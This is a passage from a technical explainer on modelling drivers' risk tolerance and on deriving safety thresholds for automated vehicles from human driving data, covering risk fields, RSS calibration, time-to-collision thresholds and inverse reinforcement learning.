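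| Overtaking a car at 7.5 or 10 m/s | Needs more distance to pass the faster car and starts at a longer time-to-collision; does not fully return to its lane | Same trends for distance and time-to-collision |
| Oncoming car on a narrow road | Moves away and slows | Drivers move away; one study found that they slow, another found no significant difference |

One set of field parameters reproduces a wide range of behaviour, which is impressive for a model fitted to one man. But Kolekar and colleagues compared trends, not amounts, and a driver who trades risk against time would show most of the same trends. In the invented example of the street outside a school, the car with a threshold and the car with a fixed weight both slowed down, but by different amounts.

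The model's failures are more informative. After overtaking, it moves back only until the risk drops below the threshold, so it stays partly in the other lane. At a junction it speeds up, because there is more open road. Kolekar and colleagues attribute these failures to missing "tactical" costs, such as the danger of a car that has not yet come into view, and propose adding them to the map. They may be right, or it may be that people keep avoiding small risks when doing so takes almost no time or effort.

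### Two drivers who react to each other

The Driver's Risk Field models other cars as moving obstacles, but when two drivers merge, each may be waiting for the other to give way. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) presents a framework for such cases based on satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough. Each driver plans for speed and comfort alone, and replans only when the perceived risk passes a personal threshold. The new plan must keep risk below a set level, so the driver treats risk as a constraint and does not trade it against speed or comfort.

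The same researchers fitted a model of this kind to human data in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour from input signals to decisions* (2023). Nine pairs of volunteers sat at separate screens that showed two converging roads from above. They could accelerate and brake but not steer. Each pair went through 11 starting conditions ten times, for 990 trials, and in every trial the cars would have collided if neither driver had reacted. The researchers asked them to keep their initial speed, about 10 metres per second, but avoid a collision. Neither driver had right of way, and a collision froze the screen for 20 seconds.

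In this model, perceived risk is the driver's estimate of the probability of a collision, regardless of severity. A driver makes a new plan when the risk exceeds an upper threshold. If the risk then stays below a lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver treats the conflict as over and returns to the desired speed. The driver never seeks out risk to get back up to the lower threshold, so it is not a target in Wilde's sense.

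The fitted upper thresholds run from 0.49 to 0.74 and the lower ones from 0.06 to 0.32. The model's driver predicts the other car's movement from its recent acceleration and does not count on it to give way. This makes the estimated collision probability high in every conflict, so the thresholds make sense only with that way of predicting. The volunteers collided in 28 of the 990 trials (2.8%) and the simulated drivers in 29, so an upper threshold of 0.5 does not mean that people will tolerate a one-in-two chance of crashing.

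Siebinga and colleagues excluded the collisions from their comparisons as edge cases. In the remaining trials, the average gap between the cars at the merge point was 4.8 metres for the model and 4.5 metres for the volunteers. Differences in threshold also explain who gave way. In the third pair, the driver on the left, with an upper threshold of 0.49, did most of the speeding up and slowing down, while the driver on the right, with a threshold of 0.63, mostly carried on and let the other driver adjust.

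The thresholds also shift with the situation, to reflect traffic rules and customs such as the expectation that the car behind avoids the collision:

$$\rho = \theta + \lambda_1 \Delta p + \lambda_2 \Delta v + \lambda_3 \Delta p\,\Delta v$$

θ is the driver's personal base value, and Δp and Δv are the driver's lead in position and speed. The λs are the same for all drivers. At equal speeds, a four-metre lead raises the upper threshold by only 0.012, while the most and least tolerant drivers differ by 0.25. The experiment had no right of way, so the adjustment can capture a habit of relying on the car behind to avoid a collision, but it cannot show how a give-way sign changes the risk people accept.

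The set-up also favoured a threshold. Volunteers were told to keep their speed unless they were about to crash, which is itself a threshold rule, and they gained nothing by arriving early.

### A band of acceptable risk from drone footage

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for risk limits in real traffic in *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment*. They used drones to film four weaving segments, which are stretches of road where an entry ramp is soon followed by an exit ramp, so that joining and leaving vehicles cross paths. They used two segments to calibrate a risk field and the other two to check it. In this risk field, the risk from a nearby vehicle grows with its mass and speed and shrinks with distance, which is adjusted for the path the vehicle will probably follow.

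Their calibration assumes that drivers keep risk between a lower and an upper limit, and it sets both as follows:

1. Take 30 encounters that look dangerous, using a time-to-collision of three seconds as the dividing line. The lowest field strength among them is the upper limit, R_max.
2. Take 100 encounters that stay safe by the same standard. Their average field strength is the preferred level, R_best.
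3. Place the lower limit as far below the preferred level as the upper limit is above it, so that R_min = 2R_best − R_max.
4. Take 200 cases in which a driver changed lane, braked sharply or accelerated sharply, and adjust the parameters of the field until the risk after the manoeuvre falls outside the limits as little as possible.

The upper limit came out at 4 and the lower limit at 1.2, which puts the preferred level at 2.6. The errors were similar on the two segments that Ma and colleagues had held out, so the fit is not specific to one place.

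The procedure still does not test whether drivers have limits, because it searches for the parameters under which they seem to have them. The upper limit depends on the three-second cut-off, and the lower limit mirrors the upper one rather than coming directly from drivers' behaviour. When Ma and colleagues applied the finished model to nearly 8,000 three-second clips of vehicles joining or leaving the road, the risk exceeded the upper limit at some point in 14.9% of them. If the upper limit of 4 is the most risk that drivers accept, drivers in about one in seven clips either accepted more or exceeded it by mistake, and the count does not distinguish the two.

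### Drivers who buy time with risk

Economists start from a driver with no limit at all. In the account of Jondrow, Bowes and Levy, in *The Optimal Speed Limit*, the best speed for a driver is the one at which the benefit of going slightly faster, a shorter journey, equals the extra cost in fuel and in the probability of an accident. Write w for the value of an hour, F(v) for the cost of fuel per kilometre, q(v) for the probability of dying per kilometre, and V for the value that the driver puts on avoiding death. Leaving injuries aside, the cost of a kilometre at speed v is

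$$\frac{w}{v} + F(v) + V\,q(v)$$

and it is lowest where

$$\frac{w}{v^2} = F'(v) + V\,q'(v)$$

The left side is the value of the time saved by a slight increase in speed, and the right side is the cost of that increase. A driver of this kind drives faster when time becomes more valuable and slower when fuel becomes more expensive, even on an empty road where the danger is far below anyone's limit. An analyst who knows w, F and q can also solve the equation for V.

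V is what economists call the value of a statistical life. If 1,000 people would each pay 1,500 dollars to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, they would together pay 1.5 million dollars to prevent one death among them.

Estimating V by comparing roads does not work, because drivers slow down where the road or the weather is bad. In *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004), speeds and death rates on American highways are almost uncorrelated for this reason. The analyst needs a change in speed that is not a response to danger.

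In 1987 the US government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways, but not urban ones, from 55 to 65 miles per hour, and 40 states did so at once. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, had complete data for 21 of these states. They compared the changes in speed and deaths with those on roads and in states that kept the old limit. Average speed rose by about 2.5 miles per hour and the fatality rate by roughly 35%. People saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At an average wage of $12.33 an hour, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 prices.

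That figure is an upper bound, because a state that accepted one more death to save $1.54 million worth of time must have valued the life at no more than that. This assumes that its legislators knew the consequences and decided as a typical voter would. Ashenfelter and Greenstone find both assumptions plausible, since a widely read report had set out the effects of speed limits and no state reversed its decision.

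The estimate is rough. The value of time saved per death ranges from −$1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, although chance could account for all the variation between states. The weighted average of all 21 states is $1.14 million, but an average of only the three statistically significant results would be $2.31 million. Ashenfelter and Greenstone use this difference to show how journals that prefer significant results can inflate the accepted value of a life.

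A later study, *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?* (van Benthem, 2015), covers California, Oregon and Washington in more detail. It compares similar highways within each state, to avoid differences between states, and counts injuries, fuel and air pollution as well as time and deaths. When the limit rose by 10 miles per hour, speeds rose by 3 to 4 miles per hour and fatal accidents by 34–60%. The added costs to society were two to seven times the benefits.

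Driving faster is easier to justify for the individual driver than for society, because the driver keeps all the time saved while other people bear part of the cost. Van Benthem calculates that driving faster is worthwhile for anyone who values their own life at $6.0 million or less. Raising the limit benefits society only if a life is valued at less than $0.9 million, or $2.0 million if the uncertain effects of pollution on adults' health are left out. The legislators either put a very low value on life or overlooked some of these costs, in which case their decision is poor evidence of what they valued.

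### Which observations fit which account

The best evidence that drivers keep risk below a threshold comes from their behaviour over a few seconds. They let the car drift within the lane and correct it only now and then. In the merging experiment, the volunteers held a constant acceleration for a while and then changed it abruptly, as if they had reconsidered at particular moments. A driver who continuously balanced risk against time would make small adjustments throughout. Neither pattern is conclusive, though, because a driver who dislikes any amount of risk, but also dislikes the effort of adjusting the wheel and pedals, would behave in much the same way.

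A fixed threshold fits less well over a whole trip. When the volunteer in the simulator was told to drive faster on the same track, his fitted threshold rose from 3,000 to 5,200, and his desired speed from 21.6 to 26 metres per second. This is one man in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody, and Kolekar and colleagues held the field and the costs constant between the two conditions, so the model had to account for much of the difference by changing the threshold. Still, a threshold that rises by 73% when speed matters more is hard to distinguish from a trade-off between risk and time.

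The threshold models also take the desired speed as given, although drivers on an open road make most of the trade-off by choosing that speed. Van Benthem cites a study by Wolff, who found that drivers with nothing in their way change speed when the price of petrol changes, and whose figures imply that they value an hour at 54% of the average wage. A limit on risk would not make drivers respond to petrol prices. However, this response shows them trading time against money, which they could do while keeping a strict limit on danger. The speed-limit studies do involve deaths, but they record the decisions of legislatures and the average speed of traffic. If the old limit had been holding drivers back, raising it would increase average speed whether drivers keep risk below a threshold or trade it against time.

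Drivers may well do both, keeping risk over the next few seconds below a threshold but changing that threshold from trip to trip according to how much they value their time. Measuring how much risk drivers take could settle the question where trends cannot, because in the invented example only the car with a fixed weight took more risk outside the school than on the ordinary street. To test for that difference in people, researchers would have to measure risk in the same unit on both kinds of street and know how much of a hurry the driver was in. An engineer who copies the volunteer's threshold of 3,000 into a car also has to decide how much of a hurry the car should be in, because at that threshold it will brake in places where the same man, told to drive faster, would have carried on.

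## How are safety thresholds taken from driving data?

The simplest way to take a threshold from driving records is to set it at a percentile of recorded behavior, such as the braking that only 1% of drivers exceed. Engineers can also start from a formula for the safe distance between two cars and fit its parameters to the records. Some researchers instead set the threshold at the point where drivers start to react, assuming that drivers can tell when a situation becomes dangerous.

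### Percentiles of observed behaviour

In 2023 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group whose members included Waymo, Volkswagen and General Motors, published guidance on using human driving to set thresholds. AVSC engineer Matthew Chee told AutoVision News that a developer chooses a situation, filters driving recordings for it, analyses them and uses the results to set targets. For passing a cyclist on a city street, the analysis might show the gap that people leave in over 60% of good driving cases. The developer then decides whether to match human drivers or be more cautious.

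The consortium advises developers to use only good driving, because the recordings also contain bad driving. Analysts therefore have to decide which passes of the cyclist count as good driving before they calculate a percentile. If they discard every pass closer than 1.5 metres, no percentile of the rest can fall below 1.5 metres, so this decision largely sets the threshold.

Exact percentiles appear in the work of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, who use them to grade the difficulty of a driving test. The test puts a self-driving car in 14 kinds of situation, such as another car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping into the road. For most of these, Liu and colleagues calculate the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision and compare it with how hard people brake in similar situations. For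 cut-ins, they used 11,701 recorded examples:

| Difficulty | Braking needed (m/s²) | Place in the human data |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 0.27 | Gentler than the 80th percentile |
| Low | 0.27–1.96 | 80th to 10th percentile |
| Medium | 1.96–4.41 | 10th to 1st percentile |
| High | 4.41–7.06 | Harder than the 1st percentile |
| Infeasible | Over 7.06 | Beyond the grip of tyres on a dry road |

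Braking counts as negative acceleration, so the 1st percentile is near the hardest braking in the data. The last boundary is calculated from physics, assuming a friction coefficient of about 0.72.

The percentiles depend on which events the analysts count. Suppose that drivers braked harder than 4.41 m/s² in 100 of 10,000 cut-ins, or 1%. If the analysts widen their definition of a cut-in and add 10,000 uneventful ones, the same 100 cases make up only 0.5%. The 1st percentile moves to gentler braking even though the drivers' behavior hasn't changed.

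The boundaries also vary with the situation. The hardest 1% of braking starts at 3.64 m/s² when another vehicle turns right across the driver's path, and at 5.59 m/s² when the driver is joining a roundabout. Drivers joining roundabouts may be more willing to brake hard, or they may misjudge gaps more often, and the percentile alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

In Liu and colleagues' test, a car passes a given situation only if it avoids a collision in every test case sampled from the low, medium and high grades. Some of these cases need harder braking than 99% of the human data, so the test does not treat human braking as a limit on what a car may do. Autoware, an open-source driving system, passed in six of the 14 situations. In a simulated town, it crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver.

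They also sorted the car's behaviour into five bands, from aggressive to ultra-conservative. Few of the bands' limits are percentiles. The limits of 0.9 and 1.5 metres for the space between the car and a pedestrian match American and German rules on overtaking, and many of the other limits are engineering judgements. By these standards, Autoware over-reacted to cut-ins in 81% of trials. It also hit a pedestrian who stepped into the road away from a crossing in 79% of trials, so a car can be more cautious than people in one situation and far more dangerous in another.

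### Risk level sets

A percentile of braking or distance describes only one quantity. In *Learning Risk Level Set Parameters from Data Sets for Safer Driving*, Pierson, Schwarting and colleagues combine the positions and speeds of all nearby vehicles into a single congestion cost, H. Each vehicle contributes an amount that falls with distance and depends on its speed and direction relative to the driver's car. They tuned this cost to the NGSIM and highD recordings and calculated it for every vehicle in every frame. A risk level set is the set of all points where H is below a chosen threshold, and the planner may use only those points.

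The researchers call H below 1 low risk, 1 to 5 medium risk, and above 5 high risk. The medium range covers most vehicles making ordinary manoeuvres, while values above 5 typically come from drivers who were swerving, tailgating or otherwise driving riskily. The upper cut-off is therefore roughly a percentile that the researchers chose by looking at examples. They support the cut-offs by showing that speeds and distances differ between the three groups. In highD, for example, the nearest vehicle is on average 17.7 metres away at low risk, 8.2 at medium and 7.4 at high. But since H is calculated from distances and relative speeds, almost any cut-offs would produce groups that differ in this way.

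The cost also misses a common danger. For a single car straight ahead at the same speed, the published formula reduces to

$$H = \frac{15}{2}\,e^{-(d/\sigma)^3}$$

where d is the distance between the centres of the two cars and σ is half a car's length. If both cars are 5 metres long and their bumpers touch, d/σ is 2 and H is about 0.003, far below the limit for low risk. Tailgating raises H only when the speeds differ or other vehicles add to the total. Time-to-collision has the same blind spot. H also contains nothing about the severity of a crash, and the high-risk group in highD was slower on average than the low-risk group (20 against 28 metres per second), partly because it includes stop-and-go traffic.

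Pierson and colleagues then gave a simulated car thresholds of 1, 3, 5 and 8 and measured how far it travelled in two minutes. With 10 other cars on the road, the threshold made no difference. In heavier traffic, a car with a higher threshold changed lanes more often and travelled further, but with 60 other cars the extra lane changes added little distance. The multiplier λ, which gives the progress gained from a slightly higher threshold, was therefore zero on the emptiest road and low on the fullest.

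Pierson and colleagues base the choice among the four thresholds on the preferred level of aggressiveness, not on the recordings. They cap this choice at a safety limit that guarantees the car can avoid a collision. They derive the limit from the braking distance, so it doesn't depend on how people drive.

### Fitting the parameters of a safety formula

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, is a set of formulas for the minimum safe distance between vehicles. The rule for following another car is to stay far enough back to stop in time if it brakes abruptly. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, give the formula as

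$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. In the worst case, the rear car keeps accelerating at a for the reaction time ρ after the front car starts to brake. The rear car then brakes at b_r, the minimum braking it can be relied on to manage, while the front car brakes at b_f, its maximum braking.

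Suppose one car follows another, both at 30 metres per second, and the rear driver takes 0.5 seconds to react while accelerating at 2 m/s². The rear car travels 15.25 metres before it brakes, reaching 31 metres per second. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs another 120.1 metres to stop. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 56.25 metres. The minimum distance between them is therefore 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 metres. If both cars brake at 6 m/s², the minimum is only about 20 metres.

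| Braking of rear and front car (m/s²) | Reaction time (s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Distance (m) | Time headway (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 0.7 |
| 4 and 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 79 | 2.6 |
| 4 and 12 | 0.5 | 2 | 98 | 3.3 |
| 4 and 8 | 1 | 3.5 | 116 | 3.9 |

The last row uses the default values in Intel's software library for RSS. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* says the braking values of 4 and 8 come from a rule of thumb taught in German driving schools, notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12, and says all the values are open for discussion. The customary German following distance in metres is half the speed in km/h. At 108 km/h (30 metres per second), that is 54 metres, less than half of what the defaults require. Intel also warns that a large difference between the two braking values would keep a car out of dense traffic. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*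 (2020) says the parameters set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

Driving data could replace the rule of thumb. Arizona's Institute of Automated Mobility, for example, set up a project to find representative values in US recordings, as it explains in *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*. The most detailed procedure comes from Huang, Elli and colleagues (2021), in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, who used recordings from Los Angeles. Elli (2021), in *AV Safety Metrics*, sets out the steps:

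1. Take three hours of drone footage from two freeway sites, with more than 30,000 vehicles, and extract the cases in which one vehicle follows another.
2. Label a case safety-critical if a driver brakes at 4 m/s² or harder, and safe otherwise. Only 0.15% of cases were critical.
3. Search for the reaction time, acceleration and two braking values that bring the formula's distance as close as possible to the distance drivers actually kept, added up over all vehicles and frames.
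4. Cross-check the two groups. With parameters from the safe cases, the formula must require at least the distance that drivers kept in the critical ones. With parameters from the critical cases, it must require no more than drivers kept in the safe ones.

The procedure makes good use of plentiful data, but the label "safe" means only that nobody braked hard. A driver who follows 10 metres behind another car counts as safe if that car happens not to stop. Step 3 also moves the formula towards the middle of observed behaviour, because minimising absolute errors tends to leave about as many drivers below the fitted distance as above it. Without the cross-check, ordinary drivers would break the fitted rule about half the time.

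The fitted reaction time was 1.92 seconds. To validate the result, Elli replaced it with 0.5 seconds, an assumed value for a self-driving car. This is reasonable if people take 1.92 seconds to react, but the fit cannot easily separate reaction time from braking. At 30 metres per second, ignoring acceleration, a reaction time of 1.92 seconds with both cars braking equally gives a distance of 58 metres. So does a reaction time of 0.5 seconds with the rear car braking at 4 m/s² and the front car at 6.45 m/s². Changing the reaction time to 0.5 seconds therefore cuts the distance to 15 metres if the fit gives the first combination, but leaves it at 58 metres if the fit gives the second. Data from a wide range of speeds would help to distinguish the two combinations.

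Other researchers have chosen RSS parameters from highD, according to *eRSS-RAMP* (2024). *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how traffic will move, uses a fixed reaction time of 0.8 seconds on highways. To avoid too much caution, it estimates limits on braking and acceleration from the past movements of surrounding vehicles. However, RSS needs the maximum braking of the car in front, and recorded drivers rarely brake as hard as their cars can. An estimate from calm traffic will therefore be too low and make the required distance too short.

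When parameters are chosen freely, the formula can also give too short a minimum distance. In the example above, if the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4 m/s², the formula gives a minimum of zero because the rear car would stop well before the point where the front car comes to rest. But the rear car is faster at first and would hit the front car before its stronger braking took effect. Koopman and colleagues found this error and corrected it by also checking the distance while both cars are still moving, which gives a minimum of 1.9 metres in this case.

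Whether people break such a rule depends heavily on the assumed braking. A driver who keeps the customary 54 metres at 30 metres per second leaves more than twice the distance the formula requires if both cars brake at 6 m/s², but breaks the rule if the driver's car is assumed to brake at 4 m/s² and the car ahead at 8 m/s². An engineer could therefore make the same driver look careful or reckless by changing these values. Choosing values that most people satisfy would make the rule look realistic, but the threshold would then be a percentile of human driving again.

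### The point where drivers change their behaviour

Al-Haideri and colleagues look for thresholds in how drivers react. They use drone recordings of a single-lane roundabout, with 46,120 observations of cars at one-second intervals. At each moment the driver has nine options: slowing down, keeping speed or speeding up, each combined with going left, straight on or right. Their latent class model assumes that drivers are partly in a routine state and partly in a defensive one, with different preferences in each. They infer these states from the drivers' choices.

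The probability of the defensive state depends on the time-to-collision (TTC):

$$P(\text{defensive}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta/\text{TTC})}}$$

The baseline α sets how defensive drivers are when no collision threatens, and β sets how much a short TTC makes them more defensive. Al-Haideri and colleagues take several candidate thresholds from the resulting curve. The two most important are the inflection point, where the probability changes fastest, and the crossover, where it equals 50%.

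| Threshold | Indicator | Only moments on a collision course | All moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection point | TTC | 1.13 s | 0.83 s |
| Inflection point | Modified TTC | 0.96 s | 0.63 s |
| Crossover | TTC | 1.99 s | 6.29 s |
| Crossover | Modified TTC | 1.46 s | 34.41 s |

The modified TTC takes into account how the cars are accelerating and turning, which should suit a roundabout better than assuming constant speed and direction. The inflection points for ordinary TTC were stable when Al-Haideri and colleagues refitted the model to ten random samples of the data, staying between 1.03 and 1.15 seconds for cars on a collision course and between 0.74 and 0.91 seconds for all moments. Their cut-off from extreme value theory was 1.57 seconds. The crossover of 34 seconds is implausible, because it would mean that drivers are as likely to be defensive as not when a collision is more than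 half a minute away.

Al-Haideri and colleagues tentatively suggest that thresholds appear only for indicators that drivers can process. People can judge whether their present speed will lead to a collision, but combining speed, acceleration and curvature may be too much for them during routine driving. They also mention a simpler possibility, that the modified time-to-collision (TTC) indicator can give false alarms in a roundabout because cars there constantly turn, brake and speed up.

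The arithmetic of the crossover explains much of the instability without any appeal to psychology. Setting the probability to 50% gives

$$\text{TTC}_{\text{crossover}} = \frac{\beta}{-\alpha}$$

For ordinary TTC on a collision course, the crossover is 3.707/1.87, or about 2 seconds. For the modified TTC at all moments, α is only −0.051, and dividing by a number so close to zero magnifies any error. The published coefficients give 26 seconds instead of 34, and changing α by one standard error either way gives 20 to 37 seconds. In the ten random samples, the crossover ranged from 4.7 to 38 seconds. Most of the information about α comes from the roughly 44,000 moments when the modified TTC predicted no collision, so this threshold depends mainly on how people drive when they have nothing to react to.

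A stable inflection point is weaker evidence of a threshold than it seems, because the assumed curve has a steepest point whenever β is positive. The model would produce one even if drivers reacted gradually. Adding TTC improved the model's fit, which shows that drivers respond to TTC. But when Al-Haideri and colleagues tested for an abrupt change at a threshold, they found no significant evidence of one. They think this may be because there were too few observations on one side of the cut-off. The data are equally consistent with drivers becoming steadily more cautious as a collision gets closer.

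Even a real change point would not show that a planner can safely wait that long. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle with a TTC of 1 second, responds after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². It can stop in time only if it is travelling at 7 m/s (25 km/h) or less. A TTC of 1 second may therefore be enough on a small roundabout, but a car at motorway speed that waited that long to brake for a queue would crash into it.

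### Does usual driving mean safe driving?

Thresholds based on human driving can allow following distances that are too short. People who set them this way often assume that whatever most drivers do is reasonably safe, partly because most drivers rarely crash, and a car that behaves as people expect is easier to drive around. But a driver can keep too short a distance for years without finding out, because the distance matters mainly when the car ahead brakes hard. In the Los Angeles recordings, braking of 4 m/s² or more occurred in only 0.15% of cases.

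According to *Distance-related behaviour on motorways*, a report by the German insurers' accident research arm (UDV), police recorded 23,190 driving errors in injury crashes on German motorways in 2022. Of these errors, 6,791 (29%) were following too closely. The share of crashes with this cause had risen from about 20% to 30% between 2009 and 2019. If drivers had also begun to follow more closely over those years, a safety threshold set at a percentile of their following distances would have fallen, even though the distance a car needs to stop stayed the same. The crash figures can't show how dangerous a given distance is, because they leave out drivers who kept that distance and did not crash.

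An analyst needs evidence from outside the distribution to argue that a usual distance is also safe. Crash rates at different following distances would help, if there were enough crashes to estimate them. A legal model of a competent driver could supply a standard, and a formula such as RSS can show which emergencies a distance allows for. With a gap of 21 metres at 30 metres per second, and the same reaction time and acceleration as before, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² just about avoids a collision if the car ahead brakes equally hard. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at a relative speed of about 10 metres per second.

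## How does inverse reinforcement learning estimate the weights?

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an analyst compares the trajectory a driver took with others the driver could have taken, and looks for the weights on time, risk and comfort that best explain the choice. This method accounts for both how close drivers came to danger and what they gained by it, while a percentile of following distances measures only how close they came.

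Many sets of weights can fit the same choices. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behaviour. For example, if every trajectory has a reward of zero, the driver's choice is as good as any other. Driving research often addresses this problem with maximum entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It assigns each trajectory a probability, making the distribution as random as possible while still matching the drivers' average behaviour.

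### From features to weights

The estimate takes five steps:

1. Choose the features. A feature is a number calculated from a trajectory, such as its average speed or shortest headway. The reward of a trajectory ζ is the weighted sum of its features, θ₁f₁(ζ) + θ₂f₂(ζ) + …, or θ·f(ζ) for short.
2. For each recorded moment, generate candidate trajectories that start from the driver's actual position and speed, and calculate their features.
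3. Start with arbitrary weights and give each candidate a probability proportional to exp(reward).
4. Average the candidates' features, counting each candidate by its probability, and compare the result with the features of the trajectory the driver took.
5. Adjust the weights to shrink the difference, and repeat steps 3 to 5 until the two match on average over all recorded moments.

The probability in step 3 is

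$$P(\zeta_i \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\zeta_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\theta\cdot f(\zeta_j)}}$$

If one candidate's reward is 1 higher than another's, the model treats the driver as about 2.7 times as likely to choose it, which allows for drivers who don't always take the best option.

The exponential follows from the demand for randomness. Entropy, −Σ P ln P, measures how random a set of probabilities is. The task is to maximise it while the expected features equal the drivers' average and the probabilities add up to 1. Adding these two conditions with multipliers θ and μ, and setting the derivative for each candidate to zero, gives

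$$-\ln P(\zeta_i) - 1 + \theta\cdot f(\zeta_i) + \mu = 0$$

so ln P is θ·f plus a constant. The weights are therefore Lagrange multipliers, like the λ that links a risk threshold to a price.

To find the weights, the analyst maximises the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to everything the drivers did. For recorded trajectories ζₙ, each with its own candidates ζₙᵢ, its logarithm is

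$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_n \left[\theta\cdot f(\zeta_n) - \ln \sum_i e^{\theta\cdot f(\zeta_{ni})}\right]$$

and its gradient, which shows in which direction to change each weight, is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_n \left[f(\zeta_n) - \sum_i P(\zeta_{ni}\mid\theta)\, f(\zeta_{ni})\right]$$

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the method adjusts each weight according to the difference between the drivers' features and the features the model expects. If the drivers went faster than the model expects, the weight on speed goes up. Researchers usually also penalize large weights slightly to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the data.

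### A worked example with two choices

In an invented example, drivers repeatedly see a car waiting to pull out of a side road, and either keep their speed or slow down. Keeping their speed always adds one unit of risk. When it saves 2 seconds, 80% of drivers do it, and when it saves 1 second, 60% do.

With two options, the model says that the log-odds of keeping speed equal the difference in reward:

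$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = w_{\text{time}} \times \text{seconds saved} - w_{\text{risk}} \times \text{added risk}$$

The odds are 4 to 1 in the first type of encounter and 1.5 to 1 in the second, so

$$2w_{\text{time}} - w_{\text{risk}} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

$$w_{\text{time}} - w_{\text{risk}} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a time weight of about 0.98, and the risk weight is then about 0.58. Dividing the risk weight by the time weight shows that these drivers accept one unit of risk to save about 0.59 seconds.

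The step-by-step method reaches the same answer. Over 100 encounters of each type, the drivers saved a total of 220 seconds and took on 140 units of risk. With both weights at zero, the model keeps speed half the time, which saves 150 seconds and adds 100 units of risk. Because the drivers took more risk than this, the first adjustment pushes the risk weight below zero, as if they enjoyed risk, while also raising the time weight. Later rounds correct the risk weight. The model's totals match the drivers' only when it keeps speed in 80 encounters of the first type and 60 of the second.

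One type of encounter is not enough to estimate both weights. With only the 2-second encounters, the analyst has a single equation, which fits a time weight of 0.69 and a risk weight of 0 as well as it fits a time weight of 2 and a risk weight of 2.61. The first pair means that drivers don't mind risk, and the second that they would give up 1.3 seconds to avoid one unit of it. More encounters of the same type would not help, because time saved and risk always rise in the same proportion. The data must include cases in which the same risk saves different amounts of time, or the same time saving involves different amounts of risk.

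Even with both types of encounters, the estimate needs many observations. With 100 independent encounters of each type, the standard error of the risk weight is 0.48, almost as large as the weight itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take more than 9,000 of each. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) lists the demand for data among the main challenges of IRL.

The weights are also larger when people choose more consistently. If 94% of drivers kept their speed in the first type and 69% in the second, both weights would be twice as large, but the trade-off would still be 0.59 seconds.

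### Studies with recorded drivers

Real drivers have more than two options, and nobody can add up exp(reward) over every possible trajectory. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) approximates the sum with a sample of trajectories and compares this method with three others. The first approximates the reward function around the recorded trajectory, the second uses only the best trajectory under the current weights, and the third trains neural networks that learn their own features.

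The data came from two American roundabouts in the INTERACTION recordings. They included 113 drives through one roundabout without interference, and 233 pairs of cars at the other in which one car merged in front of or behind the other. The features were departure from the speed limit, forward and sideways acceleration, and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. Merging had two more features, which measured how close the cars would come within the next second. Sampling gave the smallest errors and took about six minutes, while finding the best trajectory again in every round took 21 to 30 hours. On roads that were not in the training data, the average error for merging rose only from 0.066 to 0.072 metres.

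The estimated weights for merging, with forward acceleration set to 1, were 0.102 for departing from the speed limit and 0.022 and 0.007 for the two measures of closeness. Wu and colleagues took these weights to mean that people care most about forward acceleration. But they had divided each feature by its largest value in the data. If one reckless driver doubled a feature's largest value, its weight would have to double to describe the same preferences. The sampler also allowed only collision-free paths, so avoiding a crash was a fixed rule in the model and had no weight.

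Huang and colleagues asked in 2020 whether drivers share one set of weights. They estimated separate weights for each of 100 drivers in the NGSIM recordings of the US-101 freeway, and compared them with one set estimated from 20 vehicles. The candidates combined 11 target speeds with up to three lanes. Speed stood for progress, and the risk from the car ahead was

$$f_{\text{risk}} = e^{-\text{headway in seconds}}$$

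This risk feature is 0.14 at a headway of two seconds and 0.37 at one second. The data determine its weight, but the shape of its curve is an assumption. Whatever the weight, cutting the headway from two seconds to one adds 2.7 times as much risk as cutting it from three to two. Another feature added up the braking that a manoeuvre would force on other drivers. When the researchers removed it, the error of the shared weights grew from 2.68 to 3.41 metres, which suggests that drivers take some account of people behind them. The researchers set the weight on collisions to −10 by hand because this made the model more accurate than estimating it.

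Weights estimated for each driver can explain why drivers make different decisions. One driver's weight was higher for speed than for comfort, and the model gave a probability of nearly 75% to overtaking on the right, which the driver did. For another driver, comfort had the highest weight, and the model gave a probability of 88% to staying behind in the same lane.

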